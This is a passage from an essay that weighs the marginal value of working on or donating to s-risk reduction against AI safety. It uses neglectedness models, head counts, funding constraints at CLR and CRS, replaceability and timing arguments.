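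Grantmakers don't always use the logarithmic model either. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tends to treat returns to grants as logarithmic by default, perhaps partly for convenience. But in 2021 it assumed that returns diminish more slowly for the charity evaluator GiveWell, with the value of another dollar proportional to 1 ÷ R^0.375. Under that assumption, if GiveWell's funding grew tenfold, another dollar would do 42% as much good as before, compared with 32% under square-root returns and 10% under logarithmic returns.

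### An example with 25 and 1,100 people

McAleese estimated that 1,100 FTE worked on AI safety in 2025. If 25 FTE work on s-risks, and scale and tractability are the same for both problems, one more person is worth 1,100 ÷ 25 = 44 times as much on s-risks as on AI safety.

If AI safety work also reduces s-risks, the advantage is smaller. At an overlap weight of 1%, AI safety adds 11 FTE to the 25, and the ratio becomes 1,100 ÷ 36, or about 31. At 10%, it adds 110 FTE and the ratio is about 8.

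| Weight of AI safety work | Effective FTE on s-risks | Ratio, logarithmic returns | Ratio, square-root returns | Ratio, GiveWell's curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 25 | 44 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 36 | 31 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 135 | 8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The last two columns assume that both fields are on the same curve of returns, with AI safety further along it. Changing the curve affects the estimate more than changing the weight from 0% to 10%. With square-root returns, doubling the staff in AI safety would solve 6.6 times as much as doubling the staff on s-risks. Anyone who accepts that curve therefore can't also assume that the two problems are equally tractable in 80,000 Hours' sense.

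The assumption of equal scale is just as doubtful. Scale depends partly on how bad each outcome would be, which the head count doesn't measure. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and the chance of an s-risk at 0.1%. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, AI safety has 50 times the scale, which is enough to cancel the 44-fold advantage. If they consider the s-risk ten times worse, AI safety has only five times the scale, and another s-risk researcher is still worth almost nine times as much as another AI safety researcher.

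The example also leaves out the help AI safety gets from people outside the field, even though it counts the help that work on s-risks gets from AI safety. If software engineers who make AI products more reliable did as much for AI safety as 1,100 specialists, every ratio in the logarithmic column would double.

The central estimates for late 2026 are 20 FTE of dedicated s-risk work and 1,700 FTE in AI safety, a ratio of 85. Using the weighted total of 83 FTE for s-risks lowers the ratio to about 20. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems' total scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100. Factors of 44 (3.3 points) and 31 (3.0 points) are below that threshold.

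### Good reasons for a small field

A field may be small because it has little useful work to offer. 80,000 Hours says it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities on s-risks than on its top problems. Careers advisers often mean jobs when they talk about opportunities, and a field with 20 FTE will have few vacancies even if many good questions remain. But 80,000 Hours could also mean that the field is short of good ideas.

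The right response is to lower the tractability estimate. The 44-fold advantage disappears if doubling the s-risk field would solve only 1/44 as large a share of its problem as doubling the AI safety field would. A gap that large is plausible, since many estimators let tractability vary by a factor of 100.

AI safety may also have more people because it has more to do. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns diminish more slowly on problems that need more work to solve. Building a good system of global governance takes far more effort than eliminating a single parasitic disease, so its easy tasks take longer to run out. Likewise, the 1,100 people in AI safety may not have used up a larger share of their field's good opportunities than the 25 people working on s-risks have of theirs.

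Other people may have considered working on s-risks and sensibly gone elsewhere. What a newcomer should conclude from this depends on why they did. Some care less about extreme suffering than people in the field do, and neglect for that reason is a reason to join. 80,000 Hours links to an argument that someone who cares about a problem ten times as much as the average person should expect to have about ten times as much impact on it, judged by their own values, because others will have left good opportunities untouched.

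Others decline because they think the worst outcomes are very improbable, as 80,000 Hours does. That judgment is some evidence about scale, whatever one's values. Jesse Clifton doubts that anyone can tell whether interventions help or harm, and his doubts seem harder to dismiss because, as CLR's director, he had a strong incentive to conclude the opposite. People who stay in a small field are likely to be those who found its arguments most convincing, so their estimates of how promising it is will tend to be optimistic.

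Most people have never thought about s-risks, so their absence from the field isn't evidence for or against its value. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the problem's scale because informed people think s-risks are improbable shouldn't discount the field again because those same people don't work in it.

### Fields that are too small

The logarithmic model implies that the first person in a field adds the most value, which can't always be true. The first researchers have no one to learn from and may need to found an organisation before they can do much research. If a group needs two people for fundraising and operations, it produces no research until it hires a third person.

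80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales. It isn't sure even of that, because early work also shows whether a problem is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problems.

The s-risk field has already done much of this start-up work. Both organisations have support staff and introductory courses, so another researcher could start without building these. The objection applies better to safe Pareto improvements, which has about 2.5 FTE. That area could lose most of its expertise if one or two people left, and a third full-time researcher might make the others more productive by checking their proofs.

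Work on some problems also achieves almost nothing until all of it is done. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives vaccine development as an example. If progress takes a fixed amount of work, the last year of that work is no more valuable than the first, and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. Getting an AI company to adopt safe Pareto improvements could be like this. It might take theory, tests on real models and a policy the company can use, and any two of these might achieve nothing without the third.

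But nobody knows how much work that would take. If the answer could be anything from 10 to 10,000 person-years, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, then each doubling of effort has the same chance of finishing the job. Cotton-Barratt showed in earlier work that expected returns are often roughly logarithmic in such cases, even though the benefit comes all at once. The model would not apply if someone knew that the job needed 20 person-years and had received 19, and that person should do the last one.

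### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

Some critics would drop neglectedness whenever a project's impact can be estimated directly. A donor wants to know how much good another dollar will do, and the amount already spent is only one factor in that. Someone who can estimate what a particular project would achieve doesn't need to know the size of the field or assume that returns diminish.

*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) notes that multiplying the formula's three factors gives expected value only under idealised definitions, and that the factors are no longer rules of thumb when defined that way.

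To estimate the effect directly, suppose a $3m project on safe Pareto improvements has a 1% chance of persuading AI companies to use them when they otherwise wouldn't, and that this would prevent 5% of expected suffering from s-risks. The project then prevents 0.05% of that suffering in expectation, or about 0.017% per million dollars. These inputs are all invented, but someone who knows the subject could dispute each of them in a way they couldn't dispute a head count of 20. DiGiovanni, for instance, expects advanced AI systems to use these improvements without any help, which would lower the 1%.

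The critics are right that anyone who can directly estimate what more money would achieve should do so before giving much. For s-risks, though, such an estimate relies on guesses at least as shaky as the guess about what doubling the field would achieve. Neglectedness is most useful for deciding which problems to examine more closely, and for checking direct estimates afterwards. For example, CLR spent about $7.8m between July 2021 and the end of 2024. Anyone who estimated that another $1m would eliminate a tenth of all s-risks would need to explain why the earlier millions hadn't done something similar.

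### Shortages of money and of people

So far, a unit of resources could be a person or a dollar. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggests treating them separately, with effective resources equal to the square root of the product of funding and talent. Doubling only the money or only the people would then raise effective resources by 41%. The commenter's point was that extra money would make each additional person more productive.

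If we combine this with logarithmic returns, that effect disappears. The extra money also uses up some of the easy opportunities, and the two effects exactly cancel out:

ln √(funding × talent) = ½ ln(funding) + ½ ln(talent)

The value of another person then depends only on how many people are already in the field, and the value of another dollar only on how much money is already there. AI safety has about 85 times as many people as the dedicated s-risk field and 500 times as much money (roughly $850m against $1.7m). On this model, the value of contributing to s-risk work relative to AI safety is about six times as high for a donor as for a job-seeker.

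That is probably too simple. *Cause-Generality Is Hard If Some Causes Have Higher ROI* points out that problems need different mixtures of money and labour, and AI safety spends heavily on computing power. Much of CRS's work is writing, so it needs money mainly for salaries, and an extra dollar achieves little there unless someone suitable is available to hire. The organisations' own accounts of what limits their work are better evidence than the formula.

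In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk was short of money. It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Its appeal that year had three targets. The first $750,000 would have extended its reserves from six months to nine. Raising $2.17m would have given it twelve months of reserves and let it reverse some of the cuts. It would have needed $3.18m to expand the team slightly. A donor who gave the first $100,000 was therefore helping to sustain existing work. That was valuable if the alternative was losing researchers, but it didn't add anyone to the field.

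By 2025 the shortage of supervisors was more visible. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship but took only four fellows, keeping the group small to protect the quality of mentoring and the standard of its hires. More money for stipends wouldn't have removed that limit, and a record number of applications doesn't prove that there were many strong candidates. CLR still asked for money to hire researchers, and in 2026 it took eight fellows, so its capacity to supervise can grow.

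The effect of a donation depends on what the organisation would do without it. If CLR has a good candidate and can't afford the salary, a donation adds a researcher. If it can already afford everyone it wants to hire, the donation adds to its reserves. If a large funder would have filled the gap anyway, the donation frees that funder's money for its next priority, which might be ordinary AI safety. This seems to be less of a problem at CRS, which relies on individual donors.

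The minimum budget that the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) expected for 2026 is also low, at about $40,000 per FTE. CRS has a founder who doesn't need a regular salary, but the next person it hires probably will, so donors should use the cost of that next person instead of the average.

For job-seekers, the main complication is that somebody else might have taken the post. In the logarithmic model, a new researcher adds a full year of work, but if the runner-up would have done 90% as well, the person who gets the job adds only 10% of a year. The 44-fold advantage shrinks to 4.4 if this is true of s-risk jobs but not of AI safety jobs, and stays at 44 if both are equally competitive.

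So applying is most worthwhile for someone who would relieve a shortage. An experienced researcher who can supervise fellows may add several people's work, and one who brings their own funding and needs little supervision adds a year of work without taking anybody's place. A well-paid engineer who narrowly misses a job might do more by funding one, as long as CLR has another candidate it wants to hire.

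Personal fit can outweigh all of this. 80,000 Hours says that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, and it lets personal fit change a problem's score up to 100-fold. Someone who would be exceptional at testing AI models but very bad at the theory of bargaining should probably ignore a factor of 44. Fit matters much less for a donor, since anyone's money can pay for the right person.

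### Other people's future work

The comparison so far uses the number of people working now, but R in Cotton-Barratt's model is all the work ever done. This matters when fields have grown at different rates. If 25 people had worked on s-risks for ten years, they would have done 250 person-years of work. If AI safety had grown by 21% a year to reach 1,100 people, the people in it would have done about 5,400 person-years over the same period. The ratio falls from 44 to 22 because most of the people in AI safety haven't been there long.

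Cotton-Barratt notes that if nobody does a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it later, so doing it today mostly brings progress forward. In medicine, earlier progress saves people who would have died waiting. But early progress on s-risks may have no benefit until somebody builds the AI systems that could cause or prevent them.

If this happens in five years and all that matters is how much work people have done by then, one more year of work today is worth k divided by the total at the deadline. If s-risk work continues at 25 FTE, its total will be 375 person-years. If AI safety keeps growing at 21%, its total will be about 15,500, which brings the ratio of the two totals back up to 41. But if a new funder were about to pay for 75 more people to work on s-risks throughout those five years, the s-risk total would be 750 and the ratio 21. The funder's plans would halve the value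 of a researcher who starts today, even though it hadn't paid anyone yet.

80,000 Hours has no general method for allowing for future effort. It suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today, and treats future effort as a reason not to give any problem an extremely low score for neglectedness. The calculation above also treats a year of work now as equivalent to a year of work later. Early researchers can help later ones by training supervisors and discovering which ideas don't work. But experiments on today's language models may be obsolete in five years.

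AI systems that do research make the forecast even harder. If they can do thousands of person-years of s-risk research shortly before the deadline, almost any question that can wait will be easier to answer then. That would favour work that can't wait, such as stopping an early system from making a commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements, or making sure somebody asks the AI systems to study s-risks at all.

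The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked on this kind of timing problem. In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model of when to spend money on AGI safety, and concluded in the title that "we should probably be spending more now". In its review of 2022, CLR said Cook also planned to help finish a project on the marginal utility of work on existential risks and s-risks under different AGI timelines. CLR reports no results from that project in its 2025 review, although it keeps much of its strategic research private.

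Such a model could easily lead to different choices for the two problems. Short timelines leave less time for others to join, which makes a researcher who starts now more valuable. But they also leave less time for AI companies to adopt a new idea about bargaining, and s-risk researchers are still drafting their proposals for those companies.
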